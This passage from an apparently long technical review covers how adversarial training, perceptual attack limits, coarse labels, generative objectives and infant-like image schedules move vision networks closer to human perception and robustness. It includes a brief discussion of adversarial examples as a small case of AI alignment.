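| VICReg | 4 (contrast, saturation, fog, frost) | 9 of 19 |
| InfoNCE | 1 (contrast) | 0 of 19 |
| DCCA | 0 | 19 of 19 |

The study's abstract lists two corruptions for InfoNCE, but the detailed results include only contrast. The study compared each loss with ordinary training and not with the other losses, so these counts are weak evidence that VICReg is better than InfoNCE. Matching more areas did not reliably help. With DCCA, matching IT alone improved accuracy on pixelated and JPEG-compressed pictures, while matching all three areas improved nothing significantly and made each pass through the training data take about five times as long as in ordinary training.

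With DCCA, real recordings gave no significant gain over ordinary training, and shuffled recordings did much worse than real ones. This mainly shows that mismatched recordings do harm under DCCA. Shuffling made no difference with InfoNCE, so its gain on contrast looks like ordinary regularisation. VICReg provides the best evidence that the content of the recordings mattered, because shuffling reduced its accuracy on contrast, fog and frost, three of the four corruptions on which VICReg had helped.

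Regularisation can therefore account for most of the benefit from V1 recordings, while recordings from later areas seem to contribute something specific to the pictures. That contribution need not be biological, because human similarity judgements and the representations of other trained networks, like IT responses, contain information about which objects are present and how they resemble one another. Shuffling removes this information altogether, so it cannot show whether a brain is a better source than the alternatives. A fairer test would compare IT recordings with an equally informative target from a trained network. Li and colleagues came closest to this test with their second network, but they used one of its early layers to imitate V1. Networks can also match the cortex well without being trained on recordings, for example after training on coarse category labels.

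### Proposals beyond image classifiers

Researchers have begun to apply the method outside vision. *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (2026) uses recordings from the motor cortex to train networks that control movement.

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) goes much further and proposes training large general-purpose models on human brain data as well as text and images. Text, speech and ratings are products of brain activity, and Donoso argues that recordings of that activity could reveal parts of human thought that text, speech and ratings leave out. Because recordings are scarce and expensive, Donoso would use them only in selected steps, such as the stage where models now learn from human ratings. The paper is theoretical, and Donoso works at a neurotechnology company.

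## Adversarial training and whether robustness brings human-like perception

In the mouse experiment, adversarial training protected a network far better than the recordings did. Adversarial training uses no measurements of people or animals, but networks trained this way seem to respond to pictures somewhat more like people do. Some researchers therefore hope that robustness and human-like perception occur together.

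### The worst nearby image

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss L(x, y; θ) over pictures x with labels y. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the worst nearby version of each picture:

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{δ in Δ} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here δ is a change to the pixels and Δ is the set of allowed changes, such as all changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. Training alternates between the two parts. With the weights fixed, an attack such as PGD searches for the δ that raises the loss most. The usual training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed picture.

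Adversarial training changes only the images. It keeps the cross-entropy loss and the original one-hot labels, as Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) explain in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*

Suppose a classifier's "cat" logit exceeds its "dog" logit by a weighted sum of the pixel values. For one photograph of a cat, the sum is 2, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 100. An attacker who can shift every pixel by 8/255 can lower the sum by 3.14, to −1.14. This raises the cross-entropy from log(1 + e^−2) = 0.13 to log(1 + e^1.14) = 1.42. An adversarial training step therefore makes a much larger correction than an ordinary step, which would hardly change this classifier. Part of that correction shrinks the weights, which reduces the combined effect of many small pixel changes.

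Human judgement enters adversarial training only through Δ, the set of allowed changes to an image. The label stays the same for every change in Δ, which assumes that people would still give the changed image that label. Ganz and colleagues note that the ideal Δ would contain every change that doesn't alter a human observer's answer. Nobody can define that set rigorously, so researchers use simple limits on pixel distance, which have the problems described earlier.

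### Signs of human-like features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to show why ordinary and adversarial training can favour different features. One feature is 1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Many others are each only weakly related to the label. For instance, each of 10,000 such features might average 0.03 for one category and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the correct category 99.9% of the time, and ordinary training relies on it.

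An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 reverses all the weak ones, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this setting, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

Real photographs seem to contain such weak features too. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum essay from 2024, describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which a classifier was trained only on adversarial examples, such as birds perturbed so that a network took them for bicycles, and labelled as bicycles. The classifier then did well on ordinary pictures of both. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to predict the category but that people don't notice.

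If adversarial training stops a network from relying on patterns people don't notice, the features it still uses should look more familiar to them. Tsipras and colleagues checked this by plotting the gradient of the loss with respect to each input pixel. For ordinary networks the gradient looked like noise, while for adversarially trained ones it followed edges and other visible features. Researchers call gradients like these, which people can make sense of, perceptually aligned.

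Tsipras and colleagues also attacked the networks with limits much larger than those used in training, up to 50 times as large on a set of ImageNet pictures. The pictures that fooled ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the originals, while those that fooled robust networks often looked like the wrong category. They judged all this by eye and called the work on gradients exploratory.

In a later experiment, which *Ironing Out the Squiggles* also describes, Guy Gaziv and colleagues adversarially trained networks with L2 limits of up to 10, then used the networks to make perturbations of up to 30. For comparison, two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. The perturbations changed people's answers as well as the networks', even when people saw a picture for as long as 0.8 seconds. Random perturbations of size 30 had no effect on people, so the effect depended on the perturbation's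 direction.

### Pictures that look the same to a network

Researchers can also compare which differences between images a network ignores with those people ignore. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's representation of it nearly matched that of a target photograph. If the network ignores the same differences as people, the adjusted noise should look like the target to them.

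People judged whether each result was closer to the target or to the original noise. They chose the target 99.5% of the time for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training on ImageNet, and 5.3% of the time for an ordinary ResNet-50. This is a weak test of similarity, since the result only has to look more like the photograph than like noise. But people also matched the robust network's results to the right one of three similar photographs 97% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

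Robustness alone does not explain these results. The four networks in the table were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and have about the same accuracy under attack.

| Network | Accuracy under attack | People chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 52.9% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 50.9% | 96.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 51.0% | 82.0% |
| VGG16 | 48.4% | 38.8% |

VGG16 was almost as robust as the others, but its results usually looked more like noise. The ImageNet version of VGG16 scored 95.5%, so the network's design doesn't fully explain this either.

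The results also depend on the starting pictures and the search method. Nanda and colleagues repeated the search with an extra term that favoured pictures far from the target, as measured by the learned perceptual metric LPIPS. Almost every network, robust or not, then scored close to zero, and the robust ResNet-50 scored 14%. A network can therefore treat some very different pictures as the same even if the pictures found by a plain search look like the target. The exact scores are less reliable, because they were also computed with LPIPS, which attacks can fool. In the plain search, the robust ResNet-50 scored only 54% by LPIPS, compared with 99.5% when people judged the pictures.

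### Training for readable gradients

If robust networks have readable gradients, training a network to have readable gradients might make it robust. Ganz and colleagues tested this with a loss that never uses a perturbed picture:

L = cross-entropy + λ Σ_k (1 − cos(g_k, r_k))

For each category k, g_k is the change in pixels that would raise that category's logit fastest, and r_k is the target direction for g_k. The cosine between them is 1 if they point the same way. For a photograph of a dog and the category "cat", the simplest choice of r_k is a picture of a cat minus the photograph of the dog, which points from the dog towards the cat. A more elaborate choice uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into pictures in small steps. Here r_k is the step the model would take towards a cat minus the step it would take with no category specified.

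These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The attacks come from AutoAttack, with either an L2 limit of 0.5 or a limit of 8/255 per pixel.

| Training | No attack | L2 attack | 8/255 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Towards one picture per category | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Directions from a diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial training, L2 limit | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
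| Adversarial training, 8/255 limit | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

Training on gradients did make models robust, though adversarial training usually did better against the kind of attack it had trained on. But with only 5,000 training pictures from the STL dataset, training on gradients from a diffusion model did better, with 43.5% accuracy under an attack of 4/255 compared with 28.3% for adversarial training. Adding the gradient term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, also raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.5% to 45.8% under an attack of 8/255.

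The evidence that human-like perception was the cause is weaker. One arbitrary picture per category produced most of the L2 robustness, even though it is a very crude account of what people see. Perhaps any consistent set of directions would help by keeping the gradients from following the weak patterns in the training pictures. The main experiments don't include a comparison with fixed but meaningless directions, which would test this. People also didn't rate the gradients.

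Although the cosine ignores the size of the gradient, as the neural harmonizer's penalty does, the method still improved robustness. Harmonized networks might therefore be more robust than we would expect from their loss, but human region maps show only which parts of a picture matter, not how its pixels should change.

### Too much robustness

Too much robustness can make a network's gradients less readable. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, used several methods to train networks on CIFAR-10 to many levels of robustness. The gradients' alignment with human perception rose up to an intermediate level of robustness and then fell. Excessively robust networks trained on small ImageNet pictures showed the same decline.

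Srinivas and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that realistic pictures are a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. Some small changes turn one realistic picture into another, for instance by making a dog's ears slightly longer, but most only add something like noise. They prove that a network is relatively insensitive to small noise-like changes exactly when its gradient points mostly along the realistic ones. If a gradient has a realistic part of size 3 and a noise-like part of size 4, then 64% of its squared length (16/25) is noise-like. Reducing the noise-like part to 1 lowers that share to 10%, and a plot of the gradient should then look much more like a meaningful change.

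Robust training removes the noise-like part first because doing so lowers accuracy only slightly. The training pictures are all realistic, so a classifier can tell them apart without that part. It does need to respond to realistic changes, since some of them turn a cat into a dog. Training for more robustness makes the network ignore these changes too, and in the experiments accuracy then fell steeply.

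Srinivas and colleagues measured alignment by using LPIPS to compare gradients with directions from a diffusion model. LPIPS was trained on patches of photographs, and its scores for gradient plots may not match people's judgements, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. The decline still makes sense, because when the perturbation limit is large enough to change what a picture shows, the min-max objective trains the network to give an answer that people would no longer give.

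### Limits measured by perceptual distance

Instead of changing the size of the limit, researchers can change how they measure it. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the pixel limit with a limit on LPIPS distance, so the attack during training looks for

max L(x′, y; θ) over all x′ with LPIPS(x, x′) ≤ ε

Limiting LPIPS distance allows changes that are large in pixels but small by that measure, such as slight shifts in colour or position. Laidlaw and colleagues chose this limit because ordinary adversarial training protects mainly against the attack it uses. According to their slides, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on attacks with a limit on the largest pixel change classified 49% of images correctly under that kind of attack, but only 19% under an L2 attack and 5% under one that slightly bends the picture.

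Perceptual adversarial training was tested on CIFAR-10 and on 100 ImageNet categories, against five kinds of attack not used in training. On the strictest measure, a picture counts as correct only if the classifier withstands all five attacks. By this measure, perceptual training was more than twice as accurate as the next best model. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) improved on perceptual training by adding a penalty on how far the allowed changes to a picture can move a network's features.

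These results are the best evidence so far that a better account of human perception can improve robustness, because the loss and labels stay the same and only the definition of which pictures count as nearby changes. Some of the gain may come from allowing a wider variety of changes to the pictures. The training also inherits the weaknesses of LPIPS. *R-LPIPS* (2023) attacked the perceptually trained models within a limit set by a more robust version of the metric. The models withstood attacks limited by LPIPS fairly well but were highly vulnerable to the new ones. However, the new attacks may also have been stronger, because the same distance can allow more visible changes in one metric than in the other.

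### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

Most of this evidence concerns pictures close to real photographs or pictures made with a single network. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust networks on controversial stimuli, which are pictures designed to make the networks disagree. They used four networks (ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L) adversarially trained on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Under AutoAttack at the same limit, these networks classify between 42% and 62% of pictures correctly.

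To make a picture, the researchers chose two networks and two categories, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the inputs of an image generator, BigGAN, to minimise

−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. This is the sum of two cross-entropies with conflicting labels, and it is low only if each network is confident in its own answer. With six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of categories and three pictures for each combination, they made 1,008 pictures. Using a generator kept the pictures object-like. An earlier study had changed pixels directly, and when both networks were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the results.

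Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, and each picture received ten judgements. They chose between the two categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table gives the average percentage of choices that matched an individual person's.

| Compared with a person | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The four networks, on pictures made to divide them | 48.6 to 51.3 |
| The same four, on pictures made with two of the others | 64.6 to 72.0 |
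| 17 other robust networks, all pictures | 67.3 (range 60.7 to 73.2) |
| Another person | 81.3 |
| The majority of the nine other people | 85.9 |

The scores in the top row average 50% by construction, so the low average isn't evidence against the networks. The two networks always choose opposite categories, so whichever one a person chooses, exactly one network agrees. If one network agrees with people on 58% of the pictures, the other must agree on 42%. The four scores in the study do average 50.0%. Two excellent models of human vision would get the same average, as long as the search could find pictures on which they disagreed.

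Reznik and colleagues point out that the design did not force any particular network to score 50%. When they simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. This is a fair reply, but the other three networks would then have had to average about 38%. The real scores show that none of the four is much closer to people than the others, but they can't measure how close the four are as a group.

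Agreement stayed near 50% when people were unanimous or certain, but this adds little because the two networks were still on opposite sides. Taking confidence into account gave slightly more information. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, both convolutional networks, showed a weak positive match with people, while the two transformers showed no significant match.

The 17 other networks provide stronger evidence because they played no part in making or choosing the pictures, so nothing fixed their average at 50%. They agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, 14 points less than another person did. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks beat chance by only a little more than half as much as people did. The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they did not simply share an alternative way of seeing these pictures.

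Networks that were more robust did not agree with people more. Agreement did not correlate significantly with a network's size, ordinary accuracy or accuracy under attack. With only 17 networks, all fairly robust, a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected.

The 14-point gap shows that there are pictures on which people agree and robust networks often don't, but not how common such pictures are. The researchers kept the pictures that divided robust networks most strongly. The 17 other networks resemble those networks in training data and often in design, so the same pictures are likely to mislead them too. Nobody searched for pictures that divide people, partly because an attacker can't calculate gradients for a brain. On ordinary photographs of lions and race cars, networks and people would presumably agree almost always.

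The study also didn't include ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training made agreement better or worse. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 study that used small pictures on which an ordinary network and a robust one disagreed. People tended to agree with the robust one. The two findings are compatible because adversarial training constrains a network only near its training photographs, and the generated pictures are far from them. Reznik and colleagues suggest that objectives that model the images themselves might constrain the network on such pictures.

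### A small case of AI alignment

Some writers on AI safety treat adversarial examples as a small, measurable case of the AI alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people intend. People can recognise a bird but can't write down how they do it, so developers convey the concept through labelled examples. The resulting classifier may agree with people on almost every natural picture and still fail on pictures that someone has found by searching for its mistakes. A similar gap could be dangerous in a powerful system that searches for actions that would have been rated highly in training.

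*Ironing Out the Squiggles* connects this to a 2018 disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent writers on alignment. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles", odd regions where they depart from the intended concept, however much computing power developers used. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. The essay tentatively favours Christiano, mainly because Gaziv's perturbations affected people as well as robust networks.

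A commenter replied that adversarial training only treats symptoms. It also requires a list of allowed attacks and a correct label for every perturbed input. For pictures, the label comes from assuming that a small change doesn't alter what the picture shows. It is much less clear what could replace that assumption for a plan or a state of the world. There may also be adversarial examples that fool people.

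Work published two years later by Reznik and colleagues gives this objection some support. The robust networks in their study resisted small changes to photographs, but they still grouped more unusual images differently from people and from one another. This doesn't prove Yudkowsky right, because Christiano's prediction was about perturbations of natural images.

### The multi-scale defence

Stanislav Fort argues that adding one attack after another to the training set will not scale. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a classifier inspired by human eyesight instead. Our eyes constantly make small movements and see most of a scene at low resolution, so the brain never depends on one sharp, fixed image. The defence imitates this by giving the network several versions of each picture at once. For CIFAR-10, these are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, with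 random noise, shifts and changes of colour and contrast.

The defence also collects predictions from many layers of the network, because an attack that makes the final layer predict "car" often leaves earlier layers predicting "dog". It combines them using a method called CrossMax, which rescales the scores and then takes the median or a high-ranking score for each category, such as the third highest. Averaging them would let an attacker win by fooling one layer very strongly. For example, if two layers favour dog by 2 and the attacker makes a third favour car by 9, the average favours car by 1.7, but the median still favours dog by 2.

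Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. They also found that attacks on the network produced recognisable features of the target category, and proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested this independently in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained the defence with its public code and attacked 100 pictures from each dataset at the same limit. The table gives the accuracy in per cent. Each attack listed below PGD adds to the one above it.

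| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Perturbations made on a version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Averaging slopes over the random changes | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

AutoAttack had failed largely because the gradients it followed were misleading. The random changes gave a different gradient each time, and CrossMax made the loss harder to increase. Replacing CrossMax with a simple average gave usable gradients, and the resulting perturbations also fooled the full defence. Most of the reported robustness therefore came from AutoAttack failing to find attacks that worked.

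Readable gradients do not guarantee robustness, since this network had them and still failed on most pictures. This is also a reason for some caution about Ganz and colleagues' results, which rely mainly on AutoAttack. AutoAttack is probably more reliable for their networks, which use neither random inputs nor CrossMax, but an attack designed for those networks would be a useful check.

The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but it had a serious error of its own. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the limit from the end of the previous round instead of from the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort found the mistake and explains it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The figures in the table come from the corrected version. With a stronger form of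 the defence, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under attacks that kept to the limit.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack is a failure by the network. He showed a lecture audience two perturbed pictures within the 8/255 limit and a short list of categories. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the network had. If a tiny picture of a house looks like a road after the perturbation, "road" is a reasonable answer, and adversarial training would wrongly teach the network to answer "house". But two pictures can't account for a fall from 62% to 11%, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful perturbations made visual sense. To find out how often people share the network's mistake, researchers would need to show them a random sample of successful attacks, together with the originals.

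## Objectives that move closer to human judgement without human measurements

Adversarial training moves networks closer to human judgement by changing only the images, which is evidence against the idea that cross-entropy itself keeps networks far from people. Researchers have since moved networks closer by using less detailed labels, by training them to model the images as well as the labels, and by degrading the images used early in training. None of these methods uses measurements of what people perceive, though some use human knowledge indirectly.

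### Eight categories instead of a thousand

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on labels with much less information than standard one-hot labels, whereas critics of one-hot labels usually want more. They sorted ImageNet's photographs into 2 to 64 broad classes and compared the resulting networks with ones trained on the usual 1,000 categories.

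To make the classes, they ran the photographs through an existing network, such as CLIP, and calculated the principal components of its representations. The first component is the direction in which the representations vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation. Splitting the photographs at the median score on the first component gives two classes, splitting them again at the median on the second gives four, and a third split gives eight. A photograph above the median on the first and third components but not the second belongs to the class coded 101.

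With CLIP, the first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second runs from big cats to fruit on branches. Each of the eight classes contained between 94,000 and 221,000 pictures. A choice among eight classes carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 for a choice among 1,000.

The new networks were trained from random weights with ordinary cross-entropy and label smoothing. Within each network design, only the labels and the size of the last layer varied. Mehta and Bonner compared the networks with brain scans of eight people, recordings from two macaques, and the human choices in THINGS. They scored each comparison by the rank correlation between the source's similarity matrix and the network's.

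Networks trained on eight classes matched or exceeded those trained on 1,000 categories in agreement with the higher visual cortex of both species. Their advantage was clearer on human similarity judgements. A small network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes agreed with people more closely than any existing model in the comparison did, including CLIP and DINOv3, a large network trained on pictures alone. It matched people better than its 1,000-category counterpart on 82% of the 1,854 objects. Training with coarse labels on 10,000 photographs also outperformed training with 1,000 categories on a million photographs, although the coarse labels came from a network that had learned from far more pictures.

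The critics' own argument suggests why this works. With 1,000 categories, the loss doesn't directly favour putting different kinds of cat close together, but if they share one broad class, it favours giving them the same output. A coarse label therefore contains less information about each picture, but more of that information is about which things belong together.

The grouping has to be sensible. When Mehta and Bonner applied the same median splits to raw pixels, the resulting networks matched the higher visual cortex less well than an untrained network did. The table shows how classes from other sources compared with the 1,000 original categories.

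| Source of the classes | Agreement with human visual cortex | Agreement with similarity judgements |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, or networks trained on ImageNet labels | Reached the 1,000-category level | Higher with 2 to 64 classes |
| DINOv3 | Reached the 1,000-category level | Higher from 8 classes |
| WordNet | Higher only with 57 classes | Higher from 10 classes |
| Three hand-picked distinctions | About equal with 8 classes | Higher with 8 classes |

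Most of these sources contain human knowledge. CLIP learned from human captions, and WordNet is a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so that "dog" comes under "animal". The hand-picked distinctions were natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Researchers already knew that these distinctions were important in how the visual cortex is organised. A language model assigned each ImageNet category to these classes, and the researchers checked its answers. The DINOv3 result is the best evidence that the method can work when the source network is trained without captions or category labels. The WordNet versions with two, three and four classes did not beat the original categories, which shows that having few classes isn't enough.

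The lead over existing models needs some qualification, because random THINGS triplets mostly test the broad categories these networks were trained on, and the comparison did not include AligNet or other networks trained on human similarity judgements. Part of the lead may also come from how strongly a network weights broad distinctions rather than whether it represents them. When Mehta and Bonner reweighted each network's features to predict the brain scans, networks trained on eight classes approached but did not match those trained on 1,000 categories, while networks trained on 32 classes did match them. They did not reweight the features to fit the similarity judgements. Doing so in the 2022 study of existing networks made networks trained with different losses more alike.

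It is unknown how much accuracy on fine categories is lost by training on broad ones. The 1,000-category networks classified between 67% and 78% of held-out pictures correctly, depending on their design. A network with eight outputs cannot identify a dog's breed, and Mehta and Bonner did not test how well a new classifier could learn breeds from its representations. The loss could be large, since the earlier transformation that favoured broad categories lowered few-shot accuracy by 20 points. Mehta and Bonner suggest training on coarse classes first and finer ones later. They did not test robustness, though they cite a 2021 study by Seoyoung Ahn and colleagues that reports more robust representations from broad labels.

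### Classifying with an image generator

An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each category given the picture, while a generative classifier estimates the probability of the picture given each category. If all categories are equally common, both calculations should favour the same answer, but the second requires a model to learn much more about what pictures look like.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three text-to-image generators into classifiers without further training. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. For these, the method adds noise to a test photograph, then has the model remove the noise using a prompt for each category, such as "A bad photo of a dog". It repeats this at different noise levels and chooses the category whose reconstructions come closest to the original. The third,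 Parti, builds pictures piece by piece and directly gives the probability of the photograph under each prompt.

The researchers used the same 17 sets of unusual and degraded pictures as the 2021 comparison of models with people.

| Model | Shape choices | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
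| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained with noise | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

All three generators had a shape bias about as strong as people's, but only Imagen's errors resembled people's more closely than CLIP's did. The generators used one prompt per category. CLIP's shape score was 23 points higher with one prompt than with 80, so the fairer comparison is with its one-prompt score of 80%.

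Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training teaches a model to ignore fine texture. The last two rows show a test of this on an ordinary classifier. Adding similar noise during both training and testing brought ResNet-50 closer to people in shape choices, which rose from 21% to 78%, but lowered its accuracy and its error consistency with people.

Wolff and colleagues later found a simpler explanation for Imagen's lead. The version of Imagen in these tests shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail much as blurring does. They shrank the test pictures to the same size and enlarged them again before showing them to OpenCLIP, a discriminative model. OpenCLIP's error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.35, above Imagen's, and its shape choices rose from 60% to 91%, while its accuracy fell by three points.

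This largely undermines the claim that Imagen's errors are human-like because it is a generator. It explains less of the shape preference of Stable Diffusion and Parti, because they received pictures of 512 by 512 and 256 by 256 pixels respectively. Those models may lose fine detail in some other way. Jaini and colleagues noticed that the diffusion models' reconstructions usually lacked texture. The generators also differ from the classifiers in size, training pictures and the way they process text, so their shape preference could have several causes.

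Even if the generative objective helps, classifying with the diffusion models is impractical because they need at least one reconstruction for every possible category.

### Mixing cross-entropy with a model of the images

In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied the objective within a single network design to separate its effect from these other differences. They used joint energy-based models, which use an ordinary classifier's logits to assign a probability to the picture as well as to each label.

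Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training leaves the overall level of the logits free. A joint energy-based model uses that level to represent how plausible the picture is. The picture's energy is

E(x) = −log(exp(y_1) + … + exp(y_n))

and lower energy means a more plausible picture. The logits 2, 1 and −1 from the photograph of the boy give an energy of −2.35. If all three were lower by 3, the category probabilities would be the same, but the energy would be 0.65 and the network would treat the picture as about 20 times less probable.

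Turning energies into actual probabilities would require a sum over every possible picture, which nobody can compute. Training instead compares real pictures with pictures that the network itself rates as plausible. To make these, the procedure starts from an earlier sample or random noise and takes 20 small steps towards lower energy, with some noise added at each step. This resembles a PGD attack, but it makes the whole picture more plausible instead of raising the loss. The image term is then

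image loss = average energy of real pictures − average energy of generated pictures

and the full objective is

L = (1 − α) × cross-entropy + α × c × image loss

The factor c scales the two terms so that their gradients are comparable in size. If the gradient of the image loss is 50 times as long as that of cross-entropy, c is 1/50. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training, while at α = 1 the network learns only from the images, without their labels. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks at eleven values of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and compared them with people on six measurements.

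| Measurement | Best α | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of distorted patches (BAPPS) | 0.6 | Highest agreement on which patch is closer |
| Ratings of how glossy a surface looks | 0.5 | Better than both networks from an earlier study |
| Vote shares in CIFAR-10H | 0.8 | Lowest cross-entropy against the votes |
| Errors on degraded pictures | About 0.5 to 0.6 | Better than either extreme, worse than Imagen and Stable Diffusion |
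| Shape against texture | About 0.5 to 0.6 | Close to 70% shape choices |
| Important regions (ClickMe) | 0.3 | Better than either extreme |

The gloss result shows why it helps to keep the network design fixed. In 2021, Katherine Storrs and colleagues found that a generative network predicted people's gloss ratings better than a classifier did, but the two networks had different designs. In the new comparison, the purely discriminative network did better than the purely generative one, and an equal mix of the two objectives beat both of the 2021 networks. The ratings came from 20 people who judged 50 computer-generated surfaces.

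Chang Ortega and colleagues stress that the best network was never at either extreme. The generative extreme, α = 1, was bound to do poorly on vote shares, errors and shape choices, because a network trained there never receives a label and its outputs have no connection to category names. The comparison with α = 0 is more useful.

The peaks could also fall in the middle by chance. If all eleven networks were equally good and differed only by noise, each measurement would have a 9 in 11 chance of peaking somewhere other than an end, and all six would do so about 30% of the time if the measurements were independent. The size of the gain over ordinary training is therefore better evidence than the position of the peak. The position also depends on the scoring. The network chose shape more often as α rose, until it could no longer classify, and the best mix for that measurement was intermediate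 because the researchers also counted accuracy.

The improvement on the vote shares may have little to do with modelling images. At α = 0.8, cross-entropy has only a fifth of the weight, which probably makes the network less confident. Earlier experiments with CIFAR-10H showed that lower confidence alone can greatly improve this score, even with labels that contain no information about the picture. Chang Ortega and colleagues deliberately left label smoothing out of this comparison, so their results don't rule this out. They base their human limit of 0.55 on the cross-entropy between separate groups of observers, but it isn't a real limit, because a network that Peterson and colleagues trained directly on vote shares reached 0.28.

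A more specific explanation for the shape result is that a classifier can reach a low loss from small patches of texture, whereas a model of whole pictures has to assign a higher probability to a coherent object than to the same patches scattered about. The researchers tested this by moving pictures with conflicting shape and texture towards lower energy before classifying them. This increased shape choices when α was at least 0.3 and had almost no effect on the ordinary classifier.

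The image term makes training slow and unstable. For ImageNet, the researchers had to train on compressed images, and they still allotted each network four or five days on one high-end GPU. None of the six measurements involved an adversarial attack. The best value of the mixing weight α ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 across the measurements, so a developer would have to decide which human judgements matter most before choosing it.

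### Training on an infant's view

A newborn's vision is blurred, has little colour and misses faint contrasts. Children who have cataracts removed can have lasting difficulty recognising configurations such as faces, so some researchers have suggested that poor early vision helps people learn to use overall shape.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated this development in the training pictures. They used decades of measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 to schedule how the pictures change during training. In the main version, each pass through the training data stands for two months of life, and the pictures become sharper, more colourful and richer in contrast as training continues. The main experiments keep the usual loss for naming objects and the same labels.

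The blur follows from visual acuity. For a picture 224 pixels wide, their formula gives a blur width of about 9 pixels at an acuity of 20/600, and 0.3 pixels at the normal adult level of 20/20. Colour is a mixture of the original picture and a grey copy:

I = (1 − S) × grey + S × colour

where S rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult. For contrast, the method splits each picture into wave patterns and deletes the weak ones. The threshold at age t, in months, is

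T = P_max × β × (1 − C) / max(⌊t/λ⌋, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are settings. The brackets around t/λ mean rounding down. With C = 0 and β = 0.0001, one of the values the researchers tried, the method deletes every pattern whose power is below a ten-thousandth of P_max.

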